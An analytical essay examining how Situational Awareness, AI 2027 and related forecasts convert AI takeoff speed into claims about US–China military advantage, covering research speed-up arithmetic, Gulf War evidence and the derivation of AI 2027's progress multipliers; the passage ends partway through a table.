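# How AI 2027, Situational Awareness and similar scenarios turn AI takeoff speed into a US–China military outcome

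## What takeoff speed is, and why it matters in a military forecast

Takeoff speed is how long artificial intelligence takes to go from automating AI research, or a first part of it such as coding, to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In several widely read essays and scenarios from 2024 and 2025, forecasters argued that this could take only a year or so, and that how long it took would decide the military balance between the United States and China. The best known are *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

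AI 2027 and Situational Awareness both argue roughly that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it speeds up the development of better AI, so a country that is a few months ahead when this begins could soon be years ahead in technology, including weapons. Its rival might be unable to counter those weapons, even with nuclear missiles. Critics doubt that software can improve so fast on limited computing power, that new technology can be turned into military force in time, that nuclear deterrence would fail, and that a short lead would last.

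### Timelines and takeoffs

A timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Takeoff speed is how fast AI advances after that, and the two can vary independently. One forecaster might expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later, while another might not expect AGI until 2040 but expect superintelligence within six months of it. The first forecast gives rival governments ten years to watch, copy and adjust, compared with six months in the second, even though the earlier AGI date sounds more alarming.

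The date in *AI 2027*'s title makes it easy to confuse timelines with takeoff speed. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The note doesn't address takeoff speed. In the story, takeoff begins with the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best engineer's coding work, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Superintelligence follows about a year later. The group thinks takeoff could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower, so that year could be as short as ten weeks or as long as five years.

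The same distinction applies to newer forecasts. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. That estimate alone doesn't indicate how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### The two works and their readers

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team studying how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information. He attributed the firing to a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign powers from stealing its models. In June 2024 he self-published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay written to alert governments and investors. In it, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as a lead of decades in military technology.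 According to Fortune (2025), the essay circulated among policymakers and national security officials. Aschenbrenner also launched a hedge fund based on the same thesis, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, so he has a financial stake in the forecast. Some former colleagues accept much of the analysis but object to his stoking a race with China.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, one in which the Americans race on and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher, Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.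 They offered the story as a prediction. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published their recommendation, *AI 2040*, which describes a world in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040.

More than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast *80,000 Hours*. Vice President JD Vance was one of them, as Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports. This is evidence that the scenario has been read in government, but not that it has changed government decisions. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* have become standard references in security writing. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior national security figures, cites both for the idea that rapid AI progress could turn even a small initial lead into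 a decisive one.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the core argument about takeoff speed in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument did not involve rivals.

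The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* asks whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over its rivals. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 chapter summary for a reading group, defines this as a level of advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". According to Bostrom, the leaders in past technology races were between a few months and a few years ahead of the next project. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the speed of takeoff, the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence. A project six months behind stays close to the leader in capability if takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts days, the leader finishes before the other project has started. Bostrom classes takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days) (*Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group). The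 year-long takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate on that scale, although most people now would call it fast.

Grace published a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought any small group was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. He argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He allowed a partial exception for war, when technology might spread only within a handful of competing coalitions. His objection is therefore much weaker against the United States or China, which each start with a large share of the world's economy, than against a single company.

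Below, "decisive advantage" has a narrower meaning than Bostrom's. It means a lead large enough to defeat or coerce a rival, even one with nuclear weapons, without suffering unacceptable harm.

### The chain from research to war

Any forecast of this kind needs five things to happen:

1. One country leads in AI.
2. AI speeds up AI research, and the gap in capability widens.
3. The leader applies its AI to military technology, and research speeds up there too.
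4. The leader produces the new weapons and fields them in useful numbers.
5. The weapons, or the threat of them, overcome a nuclear-armed rival that has been reacting the whole time.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. AI improves when developers add compute or find better algorithms, and *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to algorithms. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and a tenfold gain in it is one order of magnitude, or OOM. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff within a year has to come largely from software-only acceleration, meaning rapid progress from better algorithms and data with little or no added compute.

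Forecasters measure that acceleration with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier in *AI 2027* accounts for the time spent running experiments as well as thinking. Experiment time matters because the supply of computing power for experiments limits how fast research can go, a constraint called the compute bottleneck. Even a hundred thousand AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results if they had too few chips.

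A high multiplier in AI research does not guarantee a similar speed-up in military research, because a new sonar has to be tested at sea, whereas algorithms can be tested in a data centre. Pruet and colleagues illustrate how much would change if the speed-up did carry over. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and are safe only while nobody can find them. Before the last of the twelve first deploys, detection science would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

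Scientific advances take time to become military capabilities such as sensor networks. This fielding lag runs from a working design to having enough weapons, trained units and doctrine to matter in war. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it, and less on the technology. Some forecasters expect AI to shorten the lag through an industrial explosion (very fast growth in physical production), in which AI directs robots and factories that build more robots and factories. The lag applies less to cyberattacks because they don't need factories.

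The last link in the chain is the rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Takeoff speed also affects what the rival does before any nuclear retaliation. Pruet and colleagues argue that when AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side would lose more by attacking than by waiting. When the benefits arrive abruptly and promise the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker side has a stronger reason to cripple the leader's AI first.

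### What a lead of a few months is worth

The link between takeoff speed and military power comes down to one multiplication. It is shorthand, and not a formula taken from any of the scenarios:

research lead in human-pace years = calendar lead × research speed-up

A human-pace year is the progress that human researchers would make in a year without AI help. A three-month lead amounts to three months of progress when research runs at its ordinary speed, but to five human-pace years when research runs twenty times faster, because that is how much work the leader did in the three months that separate it from its rival.

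Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used a version of this sum. In his reading of the past three centuries, the strongest state could on several occasions have beaten the whole world as it stood thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress now ran ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a lead of between three years and about four months would do what thirty years would have done then. (He added that he was no historian.)

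He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that his argument had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Rival projects behave like this only if each relies entirely on its own secret discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which its rivals can also use, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. The lead that should be multiplied by the speed-up is therefore the one that remains once research has sped up. If a three-month lead has shrunk to two weeks by the time research is twenty times faster, it is worth about nine months, not five years.

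Kokotajlo thought that, where many projects share in the progress, the correction pointed to nearly the opposite of his first conclusion. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Christiano, whom he quotes, also thought a major power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily.

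Diminishing returns also limit how much a lead is worth. In an example in *AI 2027*, human researchers would take another five to ten years to exhaust the easy ways to cut the cost of training a given model. AI working a hundred times as fast would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. A three-month lead at that speed would therefore yield five to ten years of progress instead of 25, and the lead would then shrink as the rival approached the same limit.

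Even if a lead survives all this, the leader can use it only if it fields its weapons before the rival has an answer in place. Suppose the fielding lag is 24 months for both sides, and the rival reaches the same design three months after the leader. Counting from when the leader has a working design, its forces are ready in month 24 and the rival's in month 27, which leaves three months in which to win or coerce. A higher research speed-up makes the leader's weapons better but does not lengthen that period. If the rival instead finds a cheaper answer that takes 18 months to put in place, such as decoys or better-hidden missile launchers, and starts in month three, it is ready in month 21, before the leader has fielded anything. A lead of months is therefore enough only if AI also shortens production or the leader relies on weapons that need little production.

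## Situational Awareness: a lead of one to three years as decades of military technology

Aschenbrenner estimates how much faster AI research would go if AI did it, then infers what a lead would be worth in war. He quantifies the speed-up and answers objections at length, but he bases the military inference mostly on an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War.

### A decade of AI progress in a year

He argues for a fast takeoff in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of AI performance by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Ten years at that pace would add up to five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold gain. By his count, a gain of that size took OpenAI from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, or from something like a preschooler to something like a smart high schooler.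 If AI could do ten years of this algorithmic work in one, the result would be another jump of that size, starting from AI as good as expert researchers.

Other estimates of the trend are close to his. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites the research firm Epoch AI, which found that better algorithms halve the compute required every eight or nine months. That is 0.40 to 0.45 OOMs a year, or a bit over 4 OOMs a decade instead of 5.

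Aschenbrenner thinks AI can take over AI research early, before anyone solves robotics, because researchers do the whole job on a computer. They read papers, think of ideas, run experiments, interpret the results and start again. He also points out that some of the field's biggest advances were simple tweaks, such as adding a layer's input back to its output.

Situational Awareness bases its figure of 100 million automated researchers on the price of AI output in 2024. It assumes that GPU fleets by 2027 will be equivalent to tens of millions of A100s (an Nvidia AI chip), at about a dollar per chip per hour. At OpenAI's prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, so thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. On the essay's rough guess that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that output matches around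 200 million people working day and night. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024.

### Why ten times and not a million

A million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, because limited compute would still be a bottleneck. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important obstacle to a fast takeoff and rules out an overnight one because of it. He settles on a tenfold speed-up because he finds it hard to believe that so many excellent researchers couldn't get at least ten times more out of each unit of compute.

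In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could make rapid progress even with limited compute for experiments. Researchers test most ideas on small models and extrapolate, and the first Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed only eight GPUs for a few days. He expects that by the time of the takeoff, a training cluster could run 100,000 GPT-4-scale experiments a year. Each gain in efficiency also frees compute for more experiments. Automated researchers could spend months of thinking time checking a single experiment for bugs, and could learn to predict which experiments aren't worth running. Colleagues at AI labs told him that getting experiments right the first time, and running only the valuable ones, would save a factor of three to ten on most projects.

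That last figure is his closest thing to direct evidence for the 10x, and it comes from conversations. It is a reasonable guess by people who know the work, but nobody had measured it at the time, though later studies have tried.

Aschenbrenner takes one counterargument from his friend James Bradbury especially seriously. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute, in which case adding researchers without adding chips would do little. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on the wrong problems and can't see what the labs already know. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without pulling far ahead. I don't think the example of academics can settle the disagreement, since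 they lack both the chips and the inside knowledge.

The next bottleneck is the part of the work that is hard to automate. If AI does 70% of a job, the people doing the other 30% soon limit how fast it gets done. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects it to cause a delay of a couple of years. In his more cautious schedule, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27 and by three times or more in 2027–28. Full automation and the tenfold pace follow around 2028, with superintelligence by the end of the decade. He expects the last step, from full automation to vastly superhuman AI, to take a year, though he allows that it could take a few months or a few years.

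Situational Awareness also accepts that there is a limit to how efficient algorithms can become. Another 25 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement would mean training a GPT-4-level model with a handful of calculations, which is absurd. But the essay argues that there is still plenty of room to improve, because 5 more OOMs would take only another decade of the existing trend, and human brains learn from far less data than AI models do.

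Ideas still get harder to find, but progress can feed itself if each tenfold gain in efficiency makes the next one less than ten times harder. On the trend, efficiency improves a hundredfold (2 OOMs) in four years. Aschenbrenner guesses that a leading lab's research staff grew about tenfold over such a period. Once AI does the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run about a hundred times as many researchers, while the next hundredfold gain would require only about ten times as many.

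The calculation's weak point is that labs' compute grew over those years along with their staff. If the extra compute produced much of the progress, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution, and a takeoff on fixed compute would slow down sooner. Aschenbrenner argues that even if progress doesn't sustain itself, a one-off, million-fold increase in research effort should yield several orders of magnitude of improvement before progress stalls.

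### From AI research to weapons research

In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Aschenbrenner described the full sequence. The intelligence explosion starts narrowly, with AI improving AI. The resulting superintelligence solves robotics, which he regards as mainly a software problem, and then speeds up research in other fields. Until robots are ready, AI could direct factory workers through glasses and earphones. He expects this to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

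*Situational Awareness* uses the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, to show how much a technological lead can matter in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights. He argues that a decisive advantage therefore doesn't require godlike technology, and concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

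A century of progress in a decade is equivalent to ten years of progress at the human pace in each calendar year. The table shows different leads multiplied by that speed-up and by two lower ones.

| Speed-up in weapons research | 3-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead | 3-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 5x | 15 months | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
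| 10x | 2.5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |

If weapons research runs ten times faster, leads of two and three years match the Gulf War gap, but a one-year lead equals only half the lower end of that gap. For a one-year lead to match it, weapons research would have to run at least twenty times faster, making a century of progress in five years. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's "less than a decade", but the low end of his range needs a much larger speed-up than the high end.

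The more serious problem is that Situational Awareness derives a tenfold speed-up for AI research, with a count of researchers and an answer to each bottleneck, then applies the same figure to military technology without a comparable derivation. It expects AI research to speed up first because that work happens entirely on computers and small experiments predict the results of large ones. Those reasons apply much less to weapons that need physical tests.

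Aschenbrenner gives reasons why weapons research might go faster but doesn't estimate how much faster. He expects a billion superintelligent researchers to work on weapons, so the speed-up could in principle exceed tenfold. They would do as much as possible in simulation, and robots would do the physical work at ten times human speed or more, after a delay of perhaps a few years. But if research only doubled in speed, even a three-year lead would amount to only six years of weapons development, well short of the Gulf War gap. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or all the frictions that could slow things down.

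The coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War also lay in equipment its troops already had and knew how to use. A research lead gives a military that kind of advantage only after the resulting equipment has reached its troops and they have learned to use it.

### When a few months might be enough

Aschenbrenner separately suggests that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if takeoff is rapid. This claim relies on a threshold rather than on multiplying the lead by the speedup, since three months at 10x is worth only two and a half years. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, one side will briefly have superintelligence while the other doesn't, and the leader might not need decades' worth of new weapons.

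Aschenbrenner's examples are hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces, swarms of small drones that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. He thinks the first superintelligences might be enough even before anyone deploys them widely. That would avoid much of the delay in fielding weapons, especially for hacking. But the claim then depends on a few specific attacks working the first time, against a rival that may have disconnected or backed up its most important systems. He hedges this claim with a "plausible" and a "perhaps", and is more confident that a lead of a couple of years would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power.

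### What won the Gulf War

Military analysts disagree about how much technology explains the result of the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) concluded that new technology produced such low losses only in combination with a large gap in skill between the two sides.

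Some of his evidence comes from comparing units. US Marines fought mainly in 1960s-era M60A1 tanks, which lacked the thermal sights and advanced armour of the Army's M1A1s. If better tanks explained the low losses, the Marines should have lost more tanks than the Army, but they lost fewer, even against Iraqi armoured divisions that fought back. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled mock enemy with simulated versions of the Soviet-made T-72s that Iraq's best units used almost always beat visiting American units with M1A1s.

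Iraqi units made mistakes that left them exposed to the new weapons. They hid tanks behind piles of loose sand, which stood out on flat desert and didn't stop American shells. Their forward posts failed to warn the main force of the attack, so many crews were out of their vehicles when it began. In the Battle of 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire.

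Researchers had reconstructed that battle in great detail, so analysts could simulate it on a computer under different conditions. With nothing changed, the Americans lost two vehicles. When the analysts corrected both Iraqi mistakes and left the technology alone, American losses rose to almost 50, more than 70% of the force. When they corrected only one mistake, the Americans lost between two and five. When they kept the Iraqi mistakes but had the Americans arrive in a straggling formation, the Americans lost more than 25. When they took away the thermal sights and air supremacy, the Americans lost 40, even against the badly prepared Iraqis. Biddle concluded that advanced technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between equally skilled ones.

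Critics offered other explanations, which Biddle answered in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Thomas Keaney stressed air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed the coalition's better picture of the battlefield, and objected that Biddle relied too heavily on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle replied that the simulation took up about eight of his article's 40 pages and tested a theory he had built from other evidence.

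Daryl Press's reply to Biddle matters most for Aschenbrenner, because Press argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. As evidence for technology, he cited the battle of Wadi Al Batin, where he thought the M1 was nearly invulnerable even at close range. Biddle answered that Iraqi gunners destroyed four M1s there despite shooting very badly, with at least 76 T-72s scoring only four to eleven hits at point-blank range. He also objected that Press was explaining the one-sided victory rather than the record low losses, which were the puzzle. Aschenbrenner claims both, saying the leader could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties.

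Biddle's account weakens the analogy with China considerably. He suspected that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment, given how its troops fought. If he was right, the technology gap of 20 to 30 years didn't decide the war. How much a similar gap would matter against China depends on how well Chinese forces fight. China's military seems to have read the war much as Aschenbrenner does. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), it mentions the quality of personnel in its studies of the war but draws its main lessons about technology and joint operations. If Chinese training has suffered as a result, an American lead in technology would count for more.

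Biddle's argument also has a limit that helps Aschenbrenner. Biddle accepted that skill can't make up for gross technological inferiority, such as that of an army with 1991 weapons facing one from 2091. His objection would therefore apply to a takeoff that put the leader 20 years ahead, but largely not to one that put it a full century ahead.

AI might also supply the skill. An army whose AI plans its operations, trains its crews and steers its drones could make fewer mistakes and exploit more of the enemy's. The security scholar Jon Lindsay doubts this in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), which criticises Aschenbrenner's essay. He argues that AI can improve sensing, prediction and weapons, but that people still have to supply the judgement about goals and values that guides them. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at about zero. His military argument relies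 on that view, because it assumes that nobody will build an AI with good judgement.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that AGI "wonder-weapons" would give their owner a significant advantage, but argues that they wouldn't remove the constraints on turning military strength into political results.

### China's route and the case for a healthy lead

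Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that the United States will be ahead. In 2024 he ranked China's AI models no higher than those of second-tier American labs, but *Situational Awareness* gives China a clear way to compete by building more than the Americans and stealing their algorithms.

He argues that China's 7-nanometre process is good enough for AI chips, since Nvidia made the A100 on a process of that class. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave one-third to one-half the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thinks China could afford this, partly because making the processor itself accounts for less than 5% of an Nvidia GPU's price. He leaves open whether China could make enough of these chips.

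Aschenbrenner sees electricity as China's advantage. He expects the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. American projects can wait years for permits.

Aschenbrenner expects American labs to have an algorithmic lead worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, that is two to four years of progress, roughly the lead his military argument depends on. But China could erase it by theft. He thinks someone could explain the key ideas in an hour-long call, and that Chinese engineers already know how to carry out large training runs. If China stole a finished automated AI researcher, it could start its own takeoff at once, and might overtake the Americans by being less careful.

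The lead therefore depends on security, and Aschenbrenner wanted the labs locked down within one to two years. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviews the essay's forecasts for specific dates and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead" of about two years. He argues that with a lead of only two months, neither side could risk slowing down, whereas two years would let the Americans spend, say, six months making their AI safe. Once it was clear that the United States and its allies would win, they could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He rejects a treaty before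 that point because either side could gain too much by secretly breaking it. He also expects whoever is behind to be strongly tempted to disable the leader's data centres before the gap becomes permanent, which is one reason he wants to offer the deal as soon as the outcome is clear.

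## AI 2027's model of takeoff: from superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year

Aschenbrenner used one figure, a tenfold speed-up, for research that AI carries out itself. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) let the speed-up grow as the AI improves, from 5 times at the start of takeoff to 2,000 times at the end. They divide takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help, and then how much faster AI would make the work. Their median estimate for all three gaps together is about a year.

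The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. Someone who expects it in 2032 can't simply add five years to the other dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that he expects an early start and a fast takeoff to go together. If automating coding takes little compute and few new algorithms, the remaining steps to superintelligence probably do too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, has since replaced this model, but the older one accompanies the story.

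### The four milestones

AI 2027 defines its milestones more strictly than their names suggest. A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research, while people still choose which experiments to run. It works 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and 5% of the company's compute is enough to run 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers.

A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including research taste, which is the ability to pick good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

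A superintelligent AI researcher is just as fast and numerous, but much better at research. If the company's best researcher is worth three median ones, this AI has to be worth nine of the best. A superintelligence has that kind of superiority in every cognitive task, compared with a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the story |
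|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, but a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) | – | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The median estimates of how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence add up to 118 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore see a large gap between the two, which they think AI would close in about a year.

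### How long people would take

To estimate the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how long OpenBrain's staff would take to build a superhuman AI researcher if they had a superhuman coder but could not use it for research. They assume that the staff and the supply of chips stay the same, and that no training run uses more compute than the one that produced the coder.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding will already have mastered research, since forecasters are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard. It gives a 25% chance that the AI will lack some skills but can learn them from new training exercises that need no extra compute, which would take people about two years. It gives another 30% chance that the exercises will need much more compute, for example because teams of AIs have to practise on large research projects. Researchers would then have to make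 training more efficient first, and the whole process would take about five years.

The remaining 30% covers a missing scientific idea, such as a way to learn from much less data. AI 2027 gives a guess of about five years for this as well, because the field got past many such obstacles in the previous decade. Excluding the 15% chance of no gap, its median is 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

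The 19 years for the second gap come from a formula with diminishing returns. Each equal step in research ability requires the same percentage increase in all the research done so far, so each step takes more years of research than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace will have been done by the time an AI matches the company's median researcher. Reaching a superhuman AI researcher takes 5 more years at that pace, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two more steps of that size away, so the total must be multiplied by 1.5 twice. That takes it from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19.

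This makes the result very sensitive to the 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland are 80% confident that the true number lies between 1 and 25. The formula gives 2.3 years for the second gap if the number is 1, and nearly 400 years if it is 25. Their published interval, which comes from a simulation, is 2.3 to 380 years.

AI 2027 uses the same formula for the third gap and guesses that the jump is one and a half times as large. The median inputs give about 80 years, while the simulation gives a median of 95 years and an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. AI 2027 says that a million years is probably too high, but that software progress on a fixed supply of chips could conceivably slow dramatically before it reached superintelligence.

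Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of how many years humans alone would need are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers can estimate how much having fewer chips would slow their work, but nobody has experience of the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one.

### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI research overall would go only 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what to try next.

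Most of the gain comes from using chips better. A company today splits its chips among several teams because any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Giving the most important team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make it 1.5 times faster. If coding took almost no time, the same change could make the team about five times faster, so the company could concentrate its chips on its most important work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this gives a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times. They multiply this by 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, by another 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and by 1.1 to 1.5 for running more elaborate experiments. They then reduce the result slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. This gives 5.8, and they settle on 5.

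Extending this method to the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417. AI 2027 sets that figure aside because it seemed too high, but acknowledges that this also counts against the multiplier of 5, which came from the same method.

To get 25 instead, they started with human researchers who work 30 times faster and then added the other differences one at a time.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
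|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster on the same chips | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 53 |
| Copies share blind spots | about 0.5 | 26 |

A researcher who works 30 times faster on the same chips has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. To estimate how much this slows research, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal Slack poll that asked AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median of the six answers was 60% of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at frontier companies needs more compute. An informal Twitter poll of 185 people gave the change some support, since respondents expected ten times more compute to help more than the Slack group did. Kokotajlo and Lifland then extended the trend from a tenth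 of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22% of normal speed, which makes the researcher about 7 times faster overall (30 times 22%). Their formula gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8. If they had kept the 60% figure, the multiplier for the first step would have been about 14.

The factor of 3 for extra researchers is a guess. More researchers can put more thought into each experiment, watch it as it runs and do theoretical work that needs few chips, but they all share the same compute.

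Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 2.5 by asking eight friends of the group, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company lies somewhere between all-median and all-best, so they took the square root, which is 2.5.

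As a check, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an earlier survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. The survey asked how fast AI would progress if each company had 30 copies of every employee, all working 30 times as fast. Answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a typical value of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical value, because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiplied it by 2.5 to account for quality, which gave about 24.

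They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well. But both use the 2.5 from the same eight people, so an error in it would move both results equally. The five employees also gave inconsistent estimates. When they estimated separate causes of speed-up, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, their answers typically multiplied to 14 instead of 5. Starting from 14, the same adjustments would give 70 instead of 24.

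The last two multipliers extend this evidence beyond the human range. The eight respondents estimated that research taste alone gives the best researchers a 3.25-fold advantage over median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above a superhuman one, and 3.25 squared is roughly 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superintelligence adds another factor of 8, raising the multiplier to 2,000. They see no sign that research taste levels off near the top of the human range, though critics think limited compute would cap the multiplier much lower.

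### One gap, step by step

The simplest way to get calendar time is to divide the human-only years by the multiplier. Lifland justifies this in the AXRP interview by arguing that the human-only estimate already includes diminishing returns, so the people and the AI face the same problem and differ only in speed.

But the multiplier rises along the way. If it stayed at 25 throughout the second gap, 19 human-only years would take nine months, and if it were 250 from the start they would take four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise it exponentially from one value to the other. Suppose that each human-only year of work raises it by the same percentage. Then:

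calendar years = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

Here H is the number of human-only years, a and b are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula cuts the work into tiny slices, divides each by the multiplier at that point, and adds the results. For the second gap it gives 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.303, which is about 0.30 years, or three and a half months.

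| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Formula (years) | Published median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
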